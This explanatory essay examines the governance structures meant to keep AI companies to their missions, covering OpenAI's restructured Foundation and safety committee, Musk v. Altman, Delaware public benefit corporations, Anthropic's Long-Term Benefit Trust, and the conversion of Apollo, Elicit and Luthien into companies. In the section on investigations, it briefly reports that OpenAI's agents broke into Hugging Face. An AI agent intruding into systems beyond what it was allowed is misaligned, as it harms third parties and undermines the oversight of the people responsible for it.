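OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost $2 billion in revenue and slightly reduce the risk of a serious cyberattack. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost revenue against the risk, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the lost revenue.

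Directors who want to release the model can still argue that the risk is tiny, or that people would benefit from having it sooner. The rule excludes one reason for releasing a dangerous model, but it doesn't determine how dangerous the model is. Not For Private Gain also calls it unfortunate that the rule doesn't clearly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission conflict, such as lobbying.

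The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend all of the board's meetings. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since before the restructuring.

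Outsiders may never learn how often the committee uses this power. The agreement with California requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the committee's decisions. If the committee delayed a model for a month, the public might not know. Part of the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board document that Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose after the restructuring.

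#### The deadline for separate directors

When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a director of the company. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least one more.

OpenAI met this deadline about seven weeks early, on September 9, 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback while working at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, he and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who aren't on both boards. (California's agreement refers to a "current" director, which could mean somebody already on the board in 2025. Delaware's version just requires two separate directors, and even these critics accept that OpenAI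 did the minimum.)

Christiano also joined the safety committee, which has the final say on releasing new models, according to a Ukrainian news article by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Christiano wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, so the Foundation gave a committee seat to someone who openly doubts the company's approach. He can argue for delaying a release, but as one member he can't impose a delay.

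### The Foundation's money

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured. By late 2026 the stake had fallen to about 22.5%, but OpenAI's value had risen. The Foundation was the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has never disclosed enough about the old caps to work this out, so the next table compares a steady 26% share with an assumed version of the caps, under which the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion paid to owners and all of any payments beyond that.

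| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $320 billion | $338 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation does better under the new deal unless the total passes about $1.32 trillion. It gains a lot if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but gives up most of the profits in the extreme case the founders designed the caps for.

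The Foundation can recover some of this through a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public would be better off with caution. The safety committee isn't allowed to consider this potential gain, but its members know about it.

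OpenAI announced that the OpenAI Foundation would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on technical solutions to AI resilience, which means helping society withstand the risks of AI. OpenAI gave no timetable. The Foundation now lists life sciences and AI resilience among its three initial programmes. The $25 billion is about a fifth of what the Foundation's stake in the company was worth in 2025, and it may have to sell shares to pay for the commitment.

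Not For Private Gain also argues that the Foundation has a conflict of interest in choosing what to fund. It could be reluctant to fund research that finds faults in OpenAI's models, and eager to fund job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. A safety group applying to the Foundation for a grant would face much the same pressure as an evaluator that charges OpenAI a fee.

### Musk v. Altman

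Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, meaning they had taken money given for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. He also accused them of unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them commit the breach.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and started selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which Brockman called the idea of forming a company without Musk "morally bankrupt".

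Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI himself and stopped funding it when they refused. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he had given his money without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

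Musk wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and send up to $150 billion to the charity. An expert witness for his side attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the $38 million Musk had donated.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim for breach of charitable trust, so it couldn't cover harm from before August 5, 2021. American Bazaar gives cut-offs of August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021 for the other two claims. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had openly created the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he said had removed the profit caps. The jury's finding was only advisory,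 but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to its donors. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the court would first have had to decide whether their communications with Musk created a charitable trust. Other founders therefore can't treat the verdict as approval for turning a charity into a company.

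Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. His case is difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge said there was substantial evidence for this one. In Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, the law professor Shubha Ghosh called a successful challenge to this kind of finding "a very rare circumstance".

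The attorneys general had won changes to the restructuring months before Musk's case reached a jury. They didn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law, because OpenAI wanted their agreement. A donor who has already given the money usually has nothing comparable to withhold. Someone who gives to a charity on condition that it remains a charity should get that condition in writing, and should see a lawyer as soon as the charity forms a company.

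### Is the Foundation really in control?

*OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of OpenAI, argues that it was never realistic to expect the Foundation to put its mission ahead of profit. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them would have to consider dismissing themselves if the Foundation considered dismissing the company's directors.

Some of them also have their own money at stake. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras. The attorneys general required a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

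Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan and particularly praised the mission-only rule and the Foundation's power over safety decisions. But it also argued that the restructuring as a whole conflicted with OpenAI's charitable purpose, and that the power to appoint directors would mean little if the people using it were loyal mainly to the company. It cited a Financial Times report that companies commonly create such voting powers to protect founders from a takeover.

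The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Not For Private Gain compared the deal with the first plan, which would have ended nonprofit control, while the later critics compared OpenAI's conduct with the charity's duties. The deal can be much better than the first plan and still leave the Foundation too weak.

The critics have a weaker case when they say that the agreement obliges the Foundation to give its safety committee proper staff and resources, because the text of California's agreement contains no such term. Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to provide this support, because part-time directors can't keep up with thousands of employees. The omission arguably matters more than a breach would, since an attorney general can't enforce a term the agreement doesn't contain.

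If the Foundation dismissed Altman again, employees could threaten to leave, as they did in November 2023, and they now own shares in a far more valuable company. The safety committee's power might be easier to use. A two-month delay to one model would harm each employee much less than losing the chief executive and seeing the company fall apart, so few would resign over it. But if the committee halted every new model for a year, staff could revolt again.

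After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation. Delaware's attorney general has served OpenAI with a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Neither investigation establishes that the Foundation failed in its duties. But under the December 2024 plan, the states would have had much less authority to investigate whether it had, because the Foundation would not have controlled the company's safety decisions.

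### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has taken its first steps towards selling shares to the public. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In July it appointed the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its boards (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026). Both joined the company's board and the Foundation's, so neither helped OpenAI meet the deadline for separate directors.

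The listing has since moved to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. OpenAI is still short of capital, so it has reason to avoid anything that might deter investors, such as the nonprofit halting its newest model.

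The Foundation will have to decide how many of its shares to keep. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from its Class N shares, which are separate from its 22.5% stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still appoint the directors. Bracy campaigned for California to intervene in the restructuring, and now wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock market listings, to examine the arrangement.

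Selling its ordinary shares would also weaken the Foundation because they help it protect the directors it appoints. If each share carries one vote on removal, then while the Foundation has 22.5%, the two-thirds needed to remove a director would require 86% of the other shareholders' votes. If the Foundation sold everything, 67% would be enough. Selling enough to pay for the whole $25 billion commitment would have little effect, since that is only 2% of the company at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and removal would still require 84% of the other shareholders' votes. Selling most of the stake to diversify would make the Foundation's finances safer, but it would give the directors it appointed more reason to worry about what other shareholders wanted.

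## Protecting the mission inside a for-profit company

A company that no charity controls has to protect its mission through its own charter, directors and shares. Founders who want this usually start by forming a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic, Apollo Research and Luthien, a small AI safety startup, all did this and then added other protections, because a PBC's legal duty is weak on its own.

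### The duty in Delaware law

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the company's charter. It doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

Suppose the four engineers' company is a PBC whose charter names detecting sabotage by AI agents as its public benefit. The board can choose the sabotage detector over the more profitable leak detector and give up $480,000 a year. It can also choose the leak detector every year, on the grounds that the company has to survive to detect sabotage.

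A court would be unlikely to overturn either decision. A director meets the duty if they have no conflict of interest and the decision is informed and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company isn't by itself a conflict, so founders who would get rich from the leak detector can still vote for it.

At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. The board picks the standards, so the engineers' company could measure success by the number of agents it monitors and report excellent progress without building the sabotage detector. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or hire anyone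 to check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, 2% of the company was worth about $28 billion, but now that it has listed, about 24,100 shares would be enough at that price. A charity worried about AI could therefore buy enough shares to sue over later decisions, but people harmed by an Anthropic model could not sue under this duty unless they owned that many.

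Shareholders who sue a PBC's directors may still lose. In July 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a challenge to the directors of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. According to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), two lenders had offered the company money on terms that could have given them 85% of its shares, and a committee of independent directors accepted without asking shareholders to vote. Some shareholders complained that the committee hadn't looked hard enough for a better deal. The court said this complaint concerned only the shareholders' financial interests. To show that the directors were uninformed, the shareholders also had to give facts about the other two interests the directors must balance, and they hadn't.

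### When the mission costs money

PBC status matters most when somebody wants to buy the company. Suppose an AI developer offers $60 million for the engineers' business and plans to shelve the software, while a security firm offers $45 million and would keep selling it. Once the directors of an ordinary Delaware company decide to sell control, they generally have to seek the best price. In the MPower case the court held that PBC directors don't have this duty, so the engineers' board could accept the $45 million for the sake of the mission. The court left open whether judges should examine such sales more closely than other decisions.

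It could also accept $60 million. The MPower directors won because the law gives PBC boards a lot of freedom, which a board can use to hand control to lenders as easily as to protect students. Shareholders usually have to approve a merger too, so investors with a majority of the votes could reject the $45 million offer and wait for a new board.

For smaller sacrifices, PBC status changes less, because directors of an ordinary company already have wide discretion. But PBC directors don't need to connect safety spending to the company's long-run value, which helps when the spending will probably never pay for itself. If the engineers lose $40,000 on each university laboratory they serve, their board can decide that the mission justifies the loss.

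Investors seem fairly relaxed about PBC status. One founder of an AI safety startup said that seed investors, who fund companies at the earliest stage, didn't care about it. That helps founders raise money, but it also suggests that those investors don't expect the status to cost them much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some stock market investors would value Anthropic less because of its PBC duty. Any such discount didn't prevent Anthropic's listing from being the largest in history.

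#### Dropping the status

A PBC can become an ordinary company by changing its charter. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote for this, and a guide to PBCs from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) still lists that rule. The current statute has no special requirement, so under Delaware's general rules the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve it.

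If later funding rounds cut the founders' stake to 40%, the other shareholders could approve the change without them, provided the board proposed it. Founders can make this harder by writing a higher voting threshold into the charter while they still control the company.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI has given up its PBC status, although some articles from 2026 still list it as a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada records, xAI had dropped its status as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, by May 2024. Musk sued OpenAI in federal court about three months after that date, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The change at xAI took more than a year to become widely known, so anyone who relies on a company's PBC status should check the state's records from time to time.

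### Reserved seats on the board

Founders can reserve board seats for directors who will put the mission first. Apollo Research (2026) has done this with the third and sixth seats on its board. The board has only three seats for now, so it has one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo. He is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Mission directors must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and their special mandate lets them put the mission above other considerations.

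A mission director can vote on anything that comes before the board, but is always in a minority. Kokotajlo has one vote of three, and after the expansion mission directors would have two of six. If Apollo's other directors wanted to move its best researchers to a profitable product, Kokotajlo could argue and vote against the move and resign in public, but he couldn't stop it.

Even so, the mission director would hear about the plan before outsiders did, because directors see the budget. How freely he can object depends on who can remove him, and Apollo didn't explain who appoints or removes mission directors when it announced the seats. If the shareholders can replace them by an ordinary vote, a mission director who becomes a serious obstacle may soon lose his seat. Apollo is still working on other safeguards.

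Luthien is developing products for companies that use AI coding agents. Its charter allows a separate "Mission Guardian Entity" to elect a director, but Luthien hasn't appointed anyone and has set no deadline for doing so. For now, protecting the mission is up to the founders, who have both signed pledges to follow it.

Luthien is waiting because it wants to adapt the structure as the company grows, which is sensible for a startup that may change its product several times. But while the seat is empty, there is no guardian to object to the company's decisions, including a decision to abolish the seat. The seat may also get harder to fill. A founder who controls the votes can appoint a guardian today, but may have to negotiate the appointment with a new investor if the company needs $20 million next year.

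### Shares with extra votes

Luthien's founders also hold shares with seven times the normal votes. If founders own a fraction f of a company's shares under this arrangement, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each, the founders' part of the vote is

7f / (7f + 1 − f).

With 20% of the shares, the founders would have 64% of the votes. They would lose their majority only if their stake fell below 12.5%. In the engineers' company, founders who had sold most of the business to investors could still elect the whole board and turn down a buyer who planned to shelve the software.

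Investors often accept unequal voting rights, at least in companies they badly want to own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Technology companies with such shares also did better than comparable stocks over their first three years. The extra votes may not be the reason, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

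Extra votes keep the founders in control, so they protect the mission only while the founders care about it. If the founders decide after five years that they only want to sell the leak detector, nobody else can stop them. A reserved board seat at least gives somebody else a vote.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic combines several of these devices. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. The founders hold a special share that decides most other votes. The table shows the five classes of shares, as described by Lichtenberg and in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing.

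| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose | No |
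| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

#### The founders' 50.1%

The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together about 10% of the company. If they gave away 80% as pledged, they would keep about 2%. With seven votes per share, as at Luthien, that stake would carry only 12.5% of the vote. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however few other shares the founders keep, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing new shares.

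A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If they can't agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days. After that, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This slows a hostile takeover, because a buyer can't replace every director at one meeting.

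#### The trust's majority

The trust's power over the board has grown in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority of the board.

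Directors elected by the trust held a majority for about a month. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors the trust had elected and three it hadn't. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026).

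The trustees elect their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four in office when Anthropic filed its S-1 were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

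#### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's share never expires, but other people can limit or change the trust's powers. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

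The details were hard to check because Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shares. Any power to abolish the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished agreement. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal report, also criticised the lack of disclosure about the trust's terms.

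The prospectus cleared up some of this. Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In a vote where the founders' share counts, outside shareholders have at most 49.9%, so they can't overrule it alone. The listing therefore seems to have moved the power to restrain the trust from investors towards the people who run and staff the company.

Employees also have a say over one of the trust's four seats. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's appointment of the "designated" director, or its removal of that director without alleging misconduct, and let employees decide, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects nominating committees to be independent, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder.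 Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

### A release the trust's directors oppose

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in $5 billion in its first three months. The chief executive wants to release it now, but the directors elected by the trust want to wait six months because they think it could help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack.

They first have to bring the decision to the board. The trust itself has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), and executives normally decide what to release. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found the prospectus unclear about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The law professor Kevin Frazier told him he hadn't seen an explicit rule that the board decides.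 OpenAI has an explicit rule that lets a committee of its Foundation halt a release.

Anthropic's board could still act, because Delaware law puts the directors in charge of the company. The board has a safety and risk committee, and in October both of the committee's members were directors the trust had elected. They could ask the full board to order a delay.

If all seven seats were filled and the trust's four directors voted together, they would outvote the other three. Generally, only the trust can remove the directors it elects, so neither the founders, with their 50.1%, nor ordinary shareholders could dismiss them. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares, but they also supply Anthropic with computing power and could influence it in other ways.

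With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote would be three against three. If the listing kept the old rule on ties, the chief executive would then decide. He wants to release the model, so a single vacancy would be enough to defeat the trust's directors.

They could also lose if one of the four changed sides. The trust could try to replace that director. If that was the designated director, the nominating committee could object and employees would vote. Most employees would probably own shares whose value depended on how well the company's models sold. But they also know more about the model than the public does, and some might be frightened of it, so we can't assume they would vote to protect the value of their shares.

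Finally, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Trustees who knew this might back down before being overruled. The staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

A court probably wouldn't settle the matter. An investor with $2 million in shares could sue over the lost $5 billion, and another could sue if the model was released and caused harm. The directors would be fairly safe in either case if they had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest.

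Anthropic's structure therefore protects strongly against outside investors, who can do little more than complain, sue or sell their shares. It protects much less against the founders and staff if they want the release themselves. The trust's directors would have the most influence when the founders were divided or unsure.

### Whether these structures change what companies do

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Lévesque doubts that legal structure alone can keep a company to its mission, and compares Google's parent Alphabet, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three say they work for humanity's benefit, but Lévesque finds that they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" whenever money and the mission conflict.

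Lévesque's explanation is that AI is extremely expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company that needs investors to pay for its next model has reason to please them even if they have no votes. This fits with Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. He concludes that Anthropic won't unilaterally slow the development of the most advanced AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research.

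We can't conclude from this comparison that structure has no effect. The three companies compete for the same customers, staff and computing power, so they would behave alike in many ways whatever their charters required. We also don't know what Anthropic would have done as an ordinary company. And the trust had elected a majority of the board for only about a month before Kreps resigned, so for most of Anthropic's record, the directors it elected couldn't have outvoted the others.

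Anthropic has given up some money for its mission, including the shares in its public benefit fund. But giving away shares doesn't slow the company down or help a competitor, so a long delay to a profitable model would be better evidence that the company's structure protects its mission.

The trust's lawyers presented it as a way to strengthen the PBC duty by letting people with no stake in the profits choose the directors who do the balancing. Frazier calls Anthropic's arrangements one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen, but also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thinks could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

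#### The case for a weak guardian

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, worry about the opposite problem, that people appointed to guard a mission may have too much power. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their main example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to have independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

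In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever, and its shares fell by more than a fifth over six months, though part of that fall was due to its failed bid for a GSK business, which also upset investors. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later split off its ice cream business.

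Fried saw the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman. He preferred Anthropic's design because a large majority of investors could end the trust. He expected this threat to keep the trustees reasonable, and said they could push the company in a certain direction but "can't go too far".

Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have given guardians this kind of power over investors, and the OpenAI example is doubtful. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review found the directors dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. Fried also gave his view in June, before the prospectus showed how much power the founders would keep after the listing.

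His argument has a more basic problem when the mission is to prevent a catastrophe. A guardian with limited power may be ideal most of the time, since trustees can be wrong and a company needs to make decisions quickly. But a guardian is most needed when a release is both very profitable and very dangerous, which is also when everyone who can overrule the trust has the most to gain from doing so. Giving the trustees more power would help only if enough staff would stay to carry out their decision.

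## Changing form after founding

Suppose the four engineers start as a charity, and two years later several banks want to buy their monitoring software. The engineers need investors' money to hire more staff, but a charity can't sell shares. They can form a company, but it has to buy the method from the charity. If they had started as a company and wanted to become a charity, the shareholders would have to give up their shares or accept payment for them, but nobody would have to buy the method.

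### A charity can only sell

The law professor Darryll Jones explains in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024) that a charity can't become a company or anything else. What people often call a conversion is a sale of what the charity owns, and the charity must use the money for charitable purposes. The charity loses nothing if it gets full value, but if the engineers' company pays $1 million for a method worth $5 million, the company's owners have in effect taken $4 million from the charity.

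The taxes on insiders who get excessive pay from a charity also apply to insiders who buy its property for less than it is worth. On a $4 million underpayment, the founders would owe $1 million, and another $8 million if they didn't correct the deal in time. The charity could also lose its tax exemption. In *Determination Letter 202547023* (2025), the IRS revoked the exemption of an educational charity that had given its operations to its founders' company for nothing and passed on donations to it.

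Santos, Irvin and Rajiyah (2025), in *Key Legal Considerations in Nonprofit Spinout Transactions*, describe how to avoid this. The charity gets an independent valuation and leaves the negotiation to directors who won't work for the new company or own any of it. The state attorney general may have to approve the deal, so Santos and colleagues suggest asking early. The founders can't keep any of the sale price, though they can own shares in the company if the charity isn't paying for them.

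If the four engineers are the charity's only directors and all plan to join the company, nobody is left to negotiate for the charity. They would have to recruit new directors to set the price their own company pays. A charity that might sell its work should therefore find outside directors before anyone has a price in mind.

### A company needs its shareholders

When a company becomes a nonprofit, its shareholders lose their ownership, and the company may have to buy out those who object, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Converting a For-Profit into a Nonprofit*. The founders can then get the company's method back only by paying for it. The company also can't become a charity just to use donations to sell the same product at a lower price. It would usually have to change whom it serves or what it charges.

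The blog suggests that setting up a new nonprofit and giving it the company's property may be simpler than converting the company. If the nonprofit applies to the IRS within 27 months, its tax exemption can date from the day it was formed.

If the engineers own all the shares, they can do this as soon as they agree. But if investors have paid $4 million for a fifth of the company, they would get nothing back from a charity. A company without customers probably can't afford to buy them out. A foundation could pay them, but it would spend up to $4 million without funding any new research. The investors would probably prefer to try another product or sell the method to an AI developer, so a struggling company is unlikely to become a charity once it has outside investors.

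### How Apollo became a company

Apollo Research began in May 2023 as a project inside Rethink Priorities, a research charity that acted as its fiscal sponsor. In its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Apollo Research wrote that it hadn't chosen a permanent legal form and might become a PBC. The choice would depend on how much philanthropic money it could get and whether it found a product that both made money and increased safety. It was wary of commercial incentives, and wrote that "in an optimal world" donors or governments would pay for everything.

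Donors could therefore have known about the possibility from the start, though some may not have. The shorter announcement on Apollo Research's (2023) own website didn't mention a for-profit. The month after the launch, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs (Good Ventures, *Apollo Research*, 2023). Its later grant brought the total to about $3.7 million.

Apollo Research had expected to leave its sponsor within a year, but leaving took more than two and a half years. On January 20, 2026, it announced that it was becoming a PBC. It gave three main reasons. AI developers increasingly wanted its research and tests, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet this demand. It thought safety work needed to happen on a much larger scale. It also expected safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

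Another reason, which Hobbhahn gave in *The case for AGI safety products*, is that AI can now do some safety research itself if somebody pays for the computing power. He thought an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on this in 2026 or 2027. Redwood's $36 million grant falls within that range, so philanthropists can afford some of this work, but Hobbhahn guessed that venture capitalists would usually move faster.

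Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property (the rights to things like software and methods) that it wanted to move, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that value. In its announcement, Apollo didn't disclose the price, the firm's name, or whether the nonprofit received cash or shares.

The new company raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y. Investors offered more than Apollo wanted to take. Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes grants for AI safety, took part in the round, so at least one philanthropic funder can share in the profits if the company does well. Apollo reserved seats for mission directors as part of the same move.

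Apollo still expects philanthropists to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. These donors will need to make sure their grants fund extra work, because a grant for research Apollo would have done anyway lets it spend more of its investors' money on the product.

In January Apollo hadn't decided what would happen to the old nonprofit, except that its remaining money would serve its mission. The nonprofit might, for example, support other people who study scheming or test AI models. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) doesn't mention the nonprofit. By May the company was offering Watcher, which blocks unwanted actions by AI coding agents, and was still studying whether future models will scheme.

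### Elicit and Luthien

Elicit, an AI tool that finds and summarises research papers, began at a nonprofit called Ought. While Elicit was still there, Ought was trying to collect donations from its users and considering more commercial versions, according to *AMA Ought*. In September 2023, Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, and most of Ought's staff moved there.

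Ought (2023) explained that three directors with no stake in the new company made the decision, with help from lawyers and an independent valuation. One of them was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Ought kept shares in Elicit and expected to do very little for several years, but it might start work again if Elicit made money for its investors.

Elicit announced at the time that it had raised $9 million and that more than 200,000 researchers used it every month. Its lead investor was Fifty Years, which also later led Apollo's round. Elicit had a popular product before it had investors, which probably made it easier to finance and value than four people with a prototype.

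Luthien became a for-profit much earlier in its life. It had joined Seldon Lab, a programme for startups that ran from January to April 2026 and accepted only for-profits. Luthien was still waiting for the IRS to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts, and it thought grants took too long to arrive in a fast-moving market. It contacted everyone who had funded the nonprofit and settled each grant separately, but didn't describe the terms, which could have included returning unspent money or letting the nonprofit finish the work.

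Luthien's founders assigned their inventions directly to the new company, so Luthien didn't think it had to transfer anything from the nonprofit. This avoids the need for a valuation only if the nonprofit never owned any of the work. If the nonprofit owned software it had paid for with a grant, the company would have to buy that software, whoever had the original idea.

### Donors take the early risk

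When a nonprofit sells its work to a company, investors can profit from research that donors paid for when it was most likely to fail. Paying the nonprofit a fair price for what the donors' money created is supposed to prevent this.

Suppose a valuer thinks the engineers' method has a 10% chance of being worth $50 million and is otherwise worthless, so values it at $5 million. The new company raises $4 million by selling 20% of its shares, which values the company at $20 million. It can't pay the charity $5 million in cash, so it gives the charity 25% of the shares instead. The founders and staff have the other 55%.

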